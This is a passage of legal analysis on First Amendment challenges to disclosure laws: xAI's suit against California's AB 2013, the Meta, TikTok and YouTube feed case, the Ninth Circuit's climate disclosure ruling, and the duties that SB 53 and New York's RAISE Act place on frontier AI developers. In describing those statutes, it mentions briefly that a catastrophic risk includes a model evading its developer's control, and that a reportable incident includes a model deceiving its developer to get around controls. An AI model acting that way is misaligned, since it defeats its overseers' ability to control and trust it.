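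The takings claim was weaker because xAI had said so little about itself. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* reports that xAI offered no proof of unique datasets, particular dataset sizes or proprietary processes that disclosure would destroy. Bernal also pointed out that a company can sue for compensation if the state does take its property. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint that xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry" made it hard to find that the company had carried its burden. Parts of the motion fit that description. Its introduction defends trade secrets with references to fertilizers and airplane parts, and often describes what AI developers in general do, even though xAI had sued as a single company.

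### Hypothetical cases and vagueness

Bernal also rejected the vagueness claim. He conceded that "high-level summary" was not very clear on its own, but the statute follows it with a precise list of topics. xAI objected that the law never defines "dataset," and Bernal replied that the company had used the word with ease throughout its complaint. xAI also said the company could not know what else it had to publish because the list of topics is open-ended. Bernal thought an open-ended list was probably clear enough, since the Ninth Circuit has upheld laws with no list.

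xAI also asked whether a developer must describe the data behind a system that it has licensed from another company. Bernal declined to answer because xAI had not alleged that it had any such system. The company had been clear, he wrote, that its challenge was as-applied, so it "must actually face such a conundrum." Yet the motion had asked for a facial ruling on vagueness as well.

The as-applied label probably affected how the judge treated the vagueness question. In the Design Code ruling eight days later, NetChoice won on vagueness without showing that any of its members had caused a child the lost sleep or hurt feelings that the judges asked about. A facial claim would have let xAI raise similar questions about AB 2013. xAI might still have lost, because a list of twelve topics gives a company much more guidance than the Design Code's phrase did. A developer that wants to argue about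 situations it does not face would do better to plead a facial vagueness claim separately from the claims about its own facts.

### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit in case No. 26-1591. Popular AI reports that Bernal paused the proceedings in his own court in the meantime, so the further evidence that he thought might change the outcome will have to wait. AB 2013 remains in force.

The parties disagree about the test as well as the result. xAI wants strict scrutiny, while California wants a more lenient test than the one Bernal used. California told the appeals court that the summaries are "classic commercial speech," according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, also urged relaxed review in a brief described in its *xAI v. Bonta*, and argued that AB 2013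 does not appear to burden xAI's speech unduly.

Precedent supports both sides. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a 2019 case in which the Ninth Circuit applied Zauderer and upheld a city's rule requiring shops to warn customers about cell phone radiation, even though scientists disagreed about the danger. Courts later struck down required cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical found in some foods, and glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientific disagreement was enough to make the warnings controversial. A list of data sources is easier to defend than any of these warnings because it does not state that the product is dangerous.

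On trade secrets, xAI argued in its reply brief that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. California answered that the law requires only general descriptions, and that xAI had not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

An as-applied plaintiff will find it hard to overcome that answer. Suppose a developer has licensed a little-known archive of engineering drawings, and its model reads blueprints unusually well as a result. The developer loses nothing if it can comply by writing "licensed technical documents," but if it must name the archive, its rivals will approach the archive's owner too. To win, the developer has to prove that the archive is valuable and secret, and that the law requires it to be named. It can prove the first point only by telling the judge about the archive. Whether it can prove the second depends on how much detail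 the law requires, which California has not specified.

California's vagueness on this point came up when the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by November 28.

The ruling would set a precedent, so it could affect many companies besides xAI even if the order protected only one developer. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* (which uses xAI's newer name, SpaceXAI) reports that California's supporters worry a broad First Amendment ruling would endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. A ruling for xAI on vagueness or trade secrets would threaten those laws much less. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of nearly thirty signatories to a brief supporting the state, thinks xAI's chances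 are "probably pretty low" but that a loss for California would be very damaging. Even Bernal's middle test would give companies a stronger basis for suing than Zauderer does.

### What Meta, TikTok and YouTube told the judge

xAI lost partly because it gave the court too little evidence about itself. Meta, TikTok and YouTube gave Judge Edward Davila a great deal, and he used it against them.

SB 976 restricts personalized feeds for minors. It also requires tools that let parents limit a child's time on such feeds, with a default of one hour a day, or switch the child to a feed that does not use the child's data. After NetChoice's facial challenge to these provisions failed, the three companies gave Davila sworn declarations about how their own feeds work.

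According to the declarations, each platform first removes or demotes posts that break its written rules, then ranks what is left. YouTube's recommendation system, for example, does not consider videos that the company has taken down for violating its guidelines. To rank posts, Meta uses models that estimate the probability that a particular user will like a post, comment on it or finish a video, and it combines those estimates into a single score. A YouTube engineering executive described the goal as predicting what will be "relevant, enjoyable, and valuable to a particular user."

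The companies argued that these steps were too intertwined to separate. If they were right, the Supreme Court's favorable remarks in Moody about content moderation would cover the entire feed. On August 5, 2026, Davila used the companies' own descriptions to separate the steps. He agreed that written rules against nudity or hate speech express a judgment about what is good or bad. But SB 976 restricts only the use of information about the user, which the companies said they use to predict what will interest that user.

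Davila thought the resulting message was roughly "we think you will find this interesting," with "this" determined by an algorithm. He observed that a platform can show cat videos to a person who keeps watching them even if nobody in the company's boardroom likes cats. The companies replied that people had designed the systems and chosen their goals, but Davila answered that a decision to maximize engagement does not express a message either.

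Meta reasonably countered that the footnote in Moody setting aside feeds that respond "solely" to users' behavior did not seem to describe Facebook, which also moderates its feed. Davila replied that including moderation does not make the whole feed expressive. His reasoning is open to question, because a magazine editor who prints whatever surveys predict readers will enjoy is still editing, and someone at Meta has to decide how to combine the predictions into a score. Davila noted that further evidence might show that the provisions are unconstitutional.

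Three companies lost after a judge learned how their algorithms worked. Withholding that information would not have helped them, because the Ninth Circuit had made the First Amendment question depend on it, and NetChoice lost because the courts did not know how the feeds worked.

Davila also rejected the companies' other arguments. They claimed that the law interfered with minors' right to receive information, but he noted that minors could still search for whatever they wanted. YouTube argued that "verified parent" was too vague, but he consulted a dictionary and disagreed.

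### Why the loss transfers poorly to disclosure laws

Davila did not decide whether California had a good enough reason for restricting feeds, because he had found no expression for the law to restrict. A company challenging a disclosure law rarely has trouble showing that the law affects its speech, since an order to write and publish a report requires it to speak whether or not its product expresses anything.

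Davila had already treated the two kinds of provision differently in December 2024, when he blocked SB 976's reporting requirement but not its feed provisions. Bernal likewise considered what kind of speech AB 2013 compels and which test applies to it, without asking whether Grok's algorithms convey a message.

A developer's own evidence can still hurt it later, when the judge chooses the level of scrutiny. If a developer described its safety evaluations as routine measurements that every laboratory performs in much the same way, California would quote that description to show that a report on the evaluations is factual and uncontroversial, and would ask for Zauderer review. If the developer instead explained that the evaluations depend on disputed judgments about which harms matter, it would have a better argument for strict scrutiny. But the state would then look for public statements in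 which the developer presented the same evaluations as objective science.

### xAI in Colorado and Minnesota

xAI opened a second front on April 9, 2026, when it filed a constitutional challenge to Colorado's AI Act, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *xAI Takes AI Transparency Fight to 9th Circuit*.

xAI still used a facial theory in its next suit, filed on July 27 over a Minnesota law against AI "nudification," the generation of realistic intimate body parts that were not in the original image. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists overbreadth among the company's claims. That claim makes sense because the law restricts speech instead of requiring a report, and its penalty of $500,000 per violation could lead AI companies to block lawful images as well.

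xAI ran into trouble over timing. It asked for emergency relief three days before the law took effect and nearly three months after the law was signed. The judge refused emergency relief because of the delay. On September 4 he denied a preliminary injunction too, mainly because xAI had not been diligent and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI appealed the same day.

Delay is especially risky for a company that challenges a law's effect on itself, because the company needs time to gather evidence of that effect. xAI waited longer in California, suing about fifteen months after AB 2013 was enacted. Judge Bernal still decided that motion on the merits, but another judge might not. A developer planning an as-applied suit should start collecting evidence when the governor signs the law.

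### What a company gains and gives up

The main advantage of an as-applied claim is that the plaintiff does not have to survey the law's effects on everyone else. Such a survey would be even harder for AB 2013 than the one NetChoice failed to produce in the Feeds case, because AB 2013 covers everyone who fine-tunes a model for public use. Bernal criticized xAI for saying too much about the industry and too little about itself, which is nearly the opposite of the criticism that defeated NetChoice. An as-applied challenge also works well for claims that depend on what a particular company owns, such as the takings claim.

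The state can still use other companies' disclosures as evidence. Sokhansanj predicts that if California accepts the general summaries that OpenAI and Anthropic have posted, xAI will probably have to show why its own would be materially different and more damaging. xAI's own summary creates a similar problem, because xAI has either complied with the law without any obvious loss or has to explain what the summary is missing.

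That explanation is the greatest drawback of suing. Filing under seal would keep the secret from competitors, but probably not from the state's lawyers, who would test it. A company may reasonably decide that its secret is safer if it publishes a vague summary than if it sues. SB 53 puts less pressure on developers because it lets them redact trade secrets from what they publish, but a takings claim against it would be weaker for the same reason.

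A trade association loses more than a single company does by giving up relief for others. If xAI won an order limited to itself, OpenAI and Anthropic would still have to describe their training data, and xAI could read their summaries without posting its own. xAI might like that arrangement, but if the Ninth Circuit adopts strict scrutiny, its competitors can also use the ruling against the next disclosure law without having shown a judge any of their own secrets.

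## November 2026: the Ninth Circuit divides California's climate disclosure laws

The 2024 rulings involved internet companies and reports about harmful or hateful content. On November 9, 2026, in Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez, the Ninth Circuit ruled on reporting requirements for large companies in every industry. It let California collect figures on the greenhouse gases that companies emit through their own operations. But it held that the First Amendment probably bars the state from requiring companies to report their suppliers' and customers' emissions or to publish reports on the financial risks they face from climate change.

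### What SB 253 and SB 261 require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws on October 7, 2023, making California the first state to require such disclosures, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 253 and later wrote SB 53.

SB 253 requires American companies that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their emissions every year in three categories. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) defines them. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls. Scope 2 covers emissions from the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers all other indirect emissions, which come from sources that belong to someone else.

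For a large cheese maker, Scope 1 would include emissions from its boilers and delivery trucks, and Scope 2 would include emissions from the power plants that supply its electricity. Scope 3 would include emissions from the cows on independent dairy farms and the refrigerators in supermarkets. The company can work out the first two from its own fuel and electricity bills, but it has to ask the farmers about the cows' emissions or use an industry average.

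SB 261 has a lower threshold, $500 million in annual revenue, and the reports it requires are less like accounting. Every two years, a company must publish a report on its website evaluating its climate-related risks and describing the steps it is taking to reduce them (Jones Day, *Ninth Circuit Enjoins SB 261's Climate-Related Risk Reporting Requirements*, 2025). The cheese maker might have to discuss whether drought will make milk more expensive, or whether a future carbon tax would hurt its sales. Gibson Dunn, the law firm representing the challengers, points out that SB 261 covers even companies that have never spoken publicly about climate change or sold products in the state. The penalty for noncompliance is up to $50,000 a year.

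### The injunction of November 2025

Six business groups sued in January 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* lists the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, its California counterpart and the American Farm Bureau Federation among the plaintiffs. The groups argued that the laws compelled speech, and also that the federal Clean Air Act overrode them and that they burdened interstate commerce. The trial court narrowed the case to the compelled-speech claim.

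Judge Otis Wright of Los Angeles refused a preliminary injunction on August 13, 2025, finding that both laws regulate commercial speech. According to *California Climate Disclosure Litigation Update* (2025), he upheld SB 253 for now because of California's interests in giving investors reliable information and reducing emissions, though he had reservations about the investor interest.

The first SB 261 reports were due on January 1, 2026, so the groups asked the Ninth Circuit for an injunction pending appeal, which would suspend the laws until the appeal was decided. Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez* describes what followed. The groups wanted a ruling by November 3, but in late October the court declined to promise one by then and scheduled argument in the appeal for January, after the reporting deadline. On November 10 the groups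 applied to the Supreme Court. On November 18 the Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261 but not SB 253, and the groups withdrew their application.

The Ninth Circuit's order in *United States of America Chamber of Commerce v. Randolph* (2025) is two sentences long and gives no reasons. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* (2025) noted that it was unclear whether the judges expected the six groups to win or merely thought a pause was fair. The order also doesn't specify whom it protects. Farella Braun + Martel's *Ninth Circuit Grants Motion To Enjoin Enforcement of SB 261 Pending Appeal* reads it together with the groups' motion, which asked the court to stop enforcement against their members. On that reading, a covered company that belonged to none of the groups still had to file by January 1.

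### How each duty fared

At the argument in January 2026, the judges spent less time on climate policy than on compelled speech. FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* describes them trying to distinguish standardized factual data from narrative that depends on a company's judgment. Their decision ten months later roughly follows that distinction. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote for the majority. Judge Mark Bennett, who had sat on the panel for both 2024 rulings, concurred in the judgment in part and dissented in part.

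Nguyen treated Scope 1 and Scope 2 reports as commercial speech. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes her explanation that they contain facts about a company's own operations and "bear on capital transactions," meaning investment decisions. She compared them to product warnings, since high emissions may signal a risk of lower returns. She distinguished them from reports that had recently drawn strict scrutiny, because no company has to "attribute culpability" or endorse the state's climate policies.

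She therefore applied intermediate scrutiny under Central Hudson and found it unnecessary to decide whether the more lenient Zauderer test applied. California had substantial interests in informing investors and in reducing emissions. On emissions, the court credited studies in which mandatory Scope 1 and Scope 2 reporting cut them by about 7 to 8 percent.

The court also rejected California's third justification, that the state needed the reports because some companies misled consumers about their environmental record. According to Morrison Foerster, the court found no evidence that companies that talk about climate change routinely mislead people. The variety of companies hurt the state's argument because California could point to some whose advertising it considered misleading, but it demanded reports from all of them.

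Scope 3 reports fared worse because they describe what other businesses do. Nguyen thought that conduct was too loosely connected to the reporting company's own operations and finances for the reports to count as commercial speech, so she applied strict scrutiny. Companies would have to collect figures from suppliers and contractors or use industry averages, and she considered neither method accurate enough to justify compelling the reports. She also considered the connection to investment decisions too remote, and California had offered no evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

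The business groups argued that California could estimate companies' emissions itself, and the court's response depended on the level of scrutiny. It rejected the argument for Scope 1 and Scope 2 under intermediate scrutiny, which gives a legislature some room to choose a more burdensome method. Under strict scrutiny, which gives almost no such room, it listed state estimates among the less burdensome alternatives that made the Scope 3 disclosure duty unlawful.

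All of SB 261 failed strict scrutiny. Nguyen wrote that it requires "subjective ideological assessments," among other information. To write the report, a company has to predict legislation, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and say how climate change should influence its business strategy. The court thought California could instead encourage voluntary disclosure or regulate emissions directly.

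The first Scope 1 and Scope 2 reports were due the next day, and the ruling left that deadline in place. The panel sent the case back to Wright to decide whether the Scope 3 duty is severable from the rest of SB 253. If it is not, Morrison Foerster expects the whole law will probably be blocked. The ruling is preliminary, so California can still produce the missing evidence on Scope 3 and emissions. But that evidence would not make the reports commercial speech, so the state would still have to satisfy strict scrutiny.

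### A facial ruling by type of report

The challenge to SB 261 was facial in substance. The plaintiffs were associations that sued almost two years before the first report was due, and the court found the law likely unconstitutional as a whole. Even an injunction limited to the associations' members would cover companies in many industries. Under the rule that the Congressional Research Service draws from the Supreme Court's cases, the associations therefore had to meet the facial standard to the extent of the injunction's reach.

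*Moody* could have been an obstacle for the challengers, because both laws cover far more kinds of business than the social media laws did, and even the number of companies is uncertain. According to The Dispute Index, the court put the figure at roughly 1,971 for SB 253 and 2,675 for SB 261. An earlier order in the same case, *Chamber v. Randolph* (C.D. Cal.), cites a sponsor's estimate of about 5,300 for SB 253. NetChoice lost in the Feeds case partly because it was unclear how many services the law covered.

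The number matters less here because the court's reasons apply to every covered company. Scope 3 concerns other people's emissions whether the company makes cheese or software, and every company that writes an SB 261 report has to make predictions about climate change. The 2024 test asks whether a duty raises the same First Amendment issues in every application, and a court can decide that here without a survey.

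That reasoning is stronger for SB 261 than for Scope 3. Investors may well learn little about a hotel chain from its suppliers' emissions. But most of the emissions connected with an oil refiner's business come from customers burning its fuel, and an investor could reasonably want to know how exposed the refiner is to a fall in demand. The refiner can also estimate those emissions fairly well from its own sales. If many of the covered companies resemble the refiner, the Scope 3 duty is easier to defend than the ruling suggests. Under *Moody*, the business groups would have to show that they don't.

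The panel assessed each type of report separately, even within a single provision. One subsection of SB 253 requires companies to report all three scopes of emissions, yet the court upheld two and rejected the third. *X Corp.* had divided AB 587's report in a similar way. By contrast, the panel in the Design Code case had blocked the entire impact assessment even though two of its eight questions might have been lawful on their own.

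The court did not divide SB 261, even though some of the disclosures it requires are not ideological. A company that says one of its warehouses may flood is making a prediction, not taking a political position. A legislature that wants part of a reporting requirement to survive a challenge would have a better chance if it separated figures from forecasts, as SB 253 does.

An injunction may not protect a company that belongs to none of the six groups. If the final order follows the groups' 2025 motion, California could in theory still enforce SB 261 against nonmembers. It would have little reason to try, because a nonmember could sue and cite the Ninth Circuit's opinion, which binds every federal trial judge in the state.

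### Oregon's drug price reports

The challengers in *Sanchez* lost on Scope 1 and Scope 2 for much the same reason that drug manufacturers had lost their challenge to an Oregon law fifteen months earlier. Oregon's House Bill 4005, passed in 2018, requires manufacturers to report pricing information to the state's Department of Consumer and Business Services. The industry's trade group, PhRMA, won summary judgment in the trial court, but the Ninth Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny and reversed in *Pharmaceutical Research & Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* on August 26, 2025.

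The case shows that a uniform duty can help the state as much as the challenger. In 2024, the challengers won without counting applications because every company had to answer the same contested questions. Oregon required every manufacturer to report the same kind of commercial information, and the court accepted the state's reason for requiring it. A longer list of manufacturers would not have helped PhRMA, because the duty was valid for the ordinary manufacturer. PhRMA needed to show that the duty was different for enough manufacturers to outweigh the rest.

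PhRMA also claimed that Oregon was taking its members' trade secrets without paying for them, but the Ninth Circuit found that the relevant factors did not support the claim. Courts usually ask how much a rule costs the owner and what the owner could reasonably have expected when it invested. The answers are likely to differ from one drug to another, which makes them hard for a trade group to prove for a whole industry. A single company has similar difficulty if it describes its secrets only in general terms, as xAI did when it challenged AB 2013.

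### Facts, forecasts and other people's conduct

Together, the two decisions strengthen states' case for requiring companies to report numbers. In 2024, Judge Smith had only suggested that a duty to measure and disclose certain risks might be acceptable. The Ninth Circuit has now upheld two duties to report numbers under intermediate scrutiny, though California's only for now. Judge Davila's 2024 order blocking the Feeds law's annual count of minors now looks harder to defend. The decisions also help California in xAI's appeal, which a different panel heard nine days after Sanchez, because Judge Bernal had also applied intermediate scrutiny to AB 2013 and a summary of training data likewise describes the company's own product.

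Sanchez also adds a limit that the 2024 rulings did not contain. A Scope 3 report is mostly numbers and takes no position on a moral question, but the court applied strict scrutiny because the numbers describe someone else's conduct. A state that wants companies to report on their suppliers or customers can therefore no longer assume that requiring only facts will avoid strict scrutiny.

The court's treatment of SB 261 is harder to apply to other laws because the court gave two reasons that do not always occur together. The reports require predictions, and they concern a politically contested subject. If prediction alone triggered strict scrutiny, much ordinary regulation would be in doubt, including the federal securities rules that require public companies to describe the main risks to their business. The safer reading is that the court objected to the combination, especially since the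 state had also prescribed the framework for the discussion. On that reading, a duty to report on catastrophic AI risk is open to challenge mainly to the extent that the risk is politically contested as well as uncertain.

WilmerHale thought further review of the ruling likely because the judges were divided, and calculated that a petition for rehearing by a larger Ninth Circuit panel was due around November 23. The Dispute Index, in an account updated November 23, still said that either side might request rehearing.

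## Frontier AI disclosure laws and the few developers they cover

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place their main duties on perhaps eight companies, all of which train large general-purpose AI models, whereas California's climate laws cover thousands of companies in every industry. A challenger to either AI law could describe each of the covered developers to a judge, which NetChoice never managed to do in its own cases. Whether that makes a facial challenge easier to win depends on which duty the challenger attacks and how the court counts the law's applications.

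### Thresholds, dates and penalties

SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and the final amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Wiley. The amendments brought New York's definitions and much of its wording into line with California's.

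The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A laboratory with little revenue of its own therefore qualifies as large if its parent company's revenue exceeds that threshold.

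The computing total includes later fine-tuning, but the developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing power. A company that slightly modifies someone else's frontier model therefore seems to fall outside both laws. AB 2013 covers anyone who substantially modifies a model for public use, and nobody could list all of those people.

California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set these limits at $10 million and $30 million, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* In both states, only large developers face these penalties, although smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties.

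| Duty | California | New York | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it and review it yearly | Same | Large developers |
| Model report | Publish it by the time the model is released | Same | All frontier developers for basic facts; large developers also for risk summaries |
| Confidential filings | Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months | Same | Large developers |
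| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of learning of the incident | All frontier developers |
| Ban on false statements | Yes | Yes | All frontier developers on catastrophic risk; large developers also on following their frameworks |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | All frontier developers; large developers must also provide an anonymous channel |
| Ownership statement | No | Every two years | Large developers |

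Most of these duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which the two laws define in nearly identical words. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

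### How many companies that is

Brookings estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. That estimate seems inconsistent with the same article's claims that no model had yet reached the threshold and that the threshold was several orders of magnitude above current training runs.

That second statement is wrong. *SB 53 FAQs*, written in 2025 about an earlier draft of the bill, already named OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have trained models with more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least a tenth of that amount. A count of five to eight is plausible for the large class, but a plaintiff would have to confirm it, because developers often do not publish how much computing power they used.

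Covered developers will be easier to identify in New York, because the state's new AI office must publish a list of the large developers that have filed ownership statements. A company that sues after the first filings could give the judge an official list of most of the companies the law covers, though it would omit any that had failed to file.

The number of covered developers will probably grow, because the threshold is fixed while training runs keep getting bigger. Mondaq's *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* cites a projection of about 30 models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by the beginning of 2030. The number of developers should rise more slowly, since one company may train several models. Cost also keeps companies out, as *SB 53 FAQs* puts a training run at the threshold in the high tens of millions of dollars.

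California also expects to revise the definitions. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027, based on factors including whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered. Only the legislature can change the thresholds.

If more developers emerge below SB 53's revenue threshold, the statute as a whole would be harder to challenge, but a challenge to the framework requirement alone would be unaffected. A new developer with $50 million in revenue would have to publish basic facts about its model and report serious incidents, but it would not have to write a safety framework or summarize its risk assessments. Each such company would therefore add applications of the duties that are easiest to defend, and none of the duties that are hardest to defend.

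### The published framework

Moody requires a court to list what a law regulates and whom it covers, and then to weigh the unconstitutional applications against the rest. For these two laws the list is short. Deciding which duties are unconstitutional is harder, because the answer depends heavily on the level of review, which courts have not settled.

Both laws center on the framework, in which a large developer must describe its approach to ten topics. These include how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. New York requires the description to be "in detail", a phrase that is not in the California statute.

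A state will compare this to publishing existing policies, which Judge Smith suggested in X Corp. might count as commercial speech. The California Legislature found that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, although some reported too little. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and has published its framework under the law. It praised the statute for leaving developers flexibility in carrying out their safety measures, and California would certainly quote that praise. The state specifies the topics a framework must cover, but each developer chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards.

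A challenger would attack the headings that the state requires developers to use. AB 587 failed partly because it made platforms describe their policies under categories the state had picked, and the climate-risk reporting requirement failed partly because it made companies discuss a contested subject within a framework the state prescribed. A developer that considers the risk of AI catastrophe overblown would still have to publish a document organized around that risk.

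The developer could also point to the weapons part of the definition, which concerns what a model tells its users. An obvious safeguard is to make the model refuse to answer, and the Design Code likewise made companies identify harmful content and plan to keep it from people. But SB 53 is narrower. It excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, and the harm it covers is mass death or enormous damage, whereas the Design Code's questions extended to material that might distress a teenager. Hardly anyone disputes that a nerve agent is harmful, but people do dispute how likely a given model is to help someone make one, and a developer has to take some position on that in its framework.

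Davis Polk, a law firm, points out that SB 53 is more than a disclosure law, because a large developer must also carry out and comply with the framework it publishes. Judge Freeman doubted that the Design Code's reports would do any good, since businesses had to write a plan but did not have to follow it. SB 53's compliance requirement answers that objection, which should help California show that the duty advances its purpose. But a developer that could owe $1 million for breaking its own promise has a reason to promise less. A company could argue that the duty to comply makes its framework vaguer and shorter than the one it used to publish voluntarily, and the older version would be good evidence.

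### The model report

The model report has two parts, and they would probably fare differently.

Every frontier developer must publish seven basic items with a new model:

- its website
- a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on its use

A facial challenge to this part looks hopeless because these are facts about the company's own product, much like the emissions disclosures that survived in Sanchez, and most would appear in any product announcement.

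A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that courts may be implicitly distinguishing disclosures that tell users how a product works from those that imply the product is harmful or undercut the company's own message. They add that this is not a formal rule. If they are right, the risk summaries are more vulnerable to challenge than the basic facts, although a company whose tests went well can report good results.

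The model report partly resembles California's climate-risk reports, since both require a company to discuss things that may never happen. But the climate law made companies produce an evaluation of their climate risks, while a model report must summarize assessments that the developer has already conducted under its own framework. A developer might report the fact that its model answered 12 of 100 test questions about growing a dangerous virus, then add its judgment that the model therefore poses no catastrophic risk. A real report would contain both kinds of statement, and a court would have to decide which kind the statute mainly requires.

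The summaries also may not be commercial speech. In Sanchez, the court connected Scope 1 and Scope 2 figures to investment decisions, and in xAI's case Judge Bernal connected training-data summaries to people choosing among AI models. A business customer might want to know how a model performed in safety tests, but the people most endangered by an AI-assisted weapon may not be customers at all. The legislature's findings mention protecting consumers once and focus much more on public trust and public safety. A developer would quote the passages on trust and safety to argue for strict scrutiny. California would answer that the findings call for "standardized, and objective reporting", and that developers publish the report when they release the product.

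### The other duties

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models. Customers don't see these filings, so the commercial-speech argument is weaker here than for the model report. Courts blocked the requirements to submit the Design Code's assessments and the charities' donor lists even though both were meant to be confidential. Smith's remark that a duty to measure certain risks and disclose them to the government might be unobjectionable supports the state. The filings consist mainly of judgments about risk, although they look like ordinary reports to a regulator.

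Developers may redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, provided they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The redaction rule does not mention confidential filings. A developer with an unusual internal use for an unreleased model might have a decent as-applied claim here, but would find it hard to turn that claim into a facial one.

Incident reports are easier to defend. A report consists of the date, a short plain statement of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as a death or injury after someone steals a model's weights. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Reporting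 this fourth kind takes judgment, so a challenger could attack it separately, perhaps for vagueness, but would have trouble getting the whole reporting duty struck down.

The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk restricts speech instead of compelling it. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Applied to a sales brochure or a filing with the state, the ban is close to ordinary fraud law. But it would also cover an executive's speech in a political debate about AI risk, and in United States v. Alvarez (2012) the Supreme Court refused to treat false statements as generally unprotected. Even within one company, then, some applications are easier to defend than others. A facial challenge would likely fail, because the legitimate applications are plain and the good-faith exception removes many of the troubling ones.

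California's whistleblower rules bar every frontier developer from preventing employees who work on critical safety risks from reporting a serious danger or a violation of the act, or punishing them for doing so. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Nearly all of these requirements regulate how a company treats its staff. The notice of rights that a developer must give these employees is compelled speech, but it resembles the workplace notices that employers commonly post.

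New York's ownership statement discloses facts about the company, including its name, its addresses and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns at least 5 percent. Unusually, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement on file. A company that regards its model's output as its own speech might argue that this requires a license to speak. That argument is weak, because the statute does not expressly let the office reject a company because of what its model says.

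New York's list of duties may also grow, since the office may consider adding reporting and publication requirements by regulation. A court can apply Moody's first step only to the rules that exist when it decides the case.

### Ten of thirty, or five of five

Suppose a simplified frontier law imposes six duties on each of five developers: the framework, the model report, the confidential filings, the incident reports, the ban on false statements and the whistleblower rules. If each duty imposed on one company counts as one application, the law has 30 applications. Suppose a court then finds the framework and the model report unconstitutional for all five developers, and the other four duties valid for all of them.

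If a company challenging the entire law shows that 10 of the law's 30 applications are invalid, it might argue that a third is a "substantial number". But it would easily lose under the stricter sentence in Moody, which requires the invalid applications to substantially outweigh the valid ones, because 20 applications are valid and only 10 are invalid.

The same company could instead challenge the framework duty and the model-report duty separately. Each duty has only five applications, all invalid, so the company would win both challenges under either version of the test, and even under the Salerno rule, which requires that a law have no valid application. The facts and constitutional reasoning are the same as before, but the test is now applied to each duty separately.

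Smith's March 2026 opinion in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* supports analyzing a law provision by provision, since it required NetChoice to satisfy the facial standard "as to each challenged provision". A developer would be foolish to challenge SB 53 as a whole, because California could then count the whistleblower rules among the law's valid applications.

The state could also argue for a different way of counting applications, by asking the court to split the model report into its basic facts and its risk summaries. There are 11 items in all, so five developers would have 55 applications, and only the 20 that involve risk summaries would be in serious doubt. The challenger would reply that the risk summaries are a distinct duty and that all 20 of those applications are invalid. Ninth Circuit panels reached different results on splitting in the Design Code case and in Sanchez. SB 53 puts the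 basic facts and the risk summaries in different paragraphs, which makes a split more likely.

The result changes again if the court counts documents. If each of the five developers publishes one framework and four model reports a year, and makes four confidential filings, they produce 45 documents. With the frameworks and model reports invalid, 25 of the 45 fail. A law that was two-thirds valid when the court counted duties is mostly invalid by this count, because the developers release new models often.

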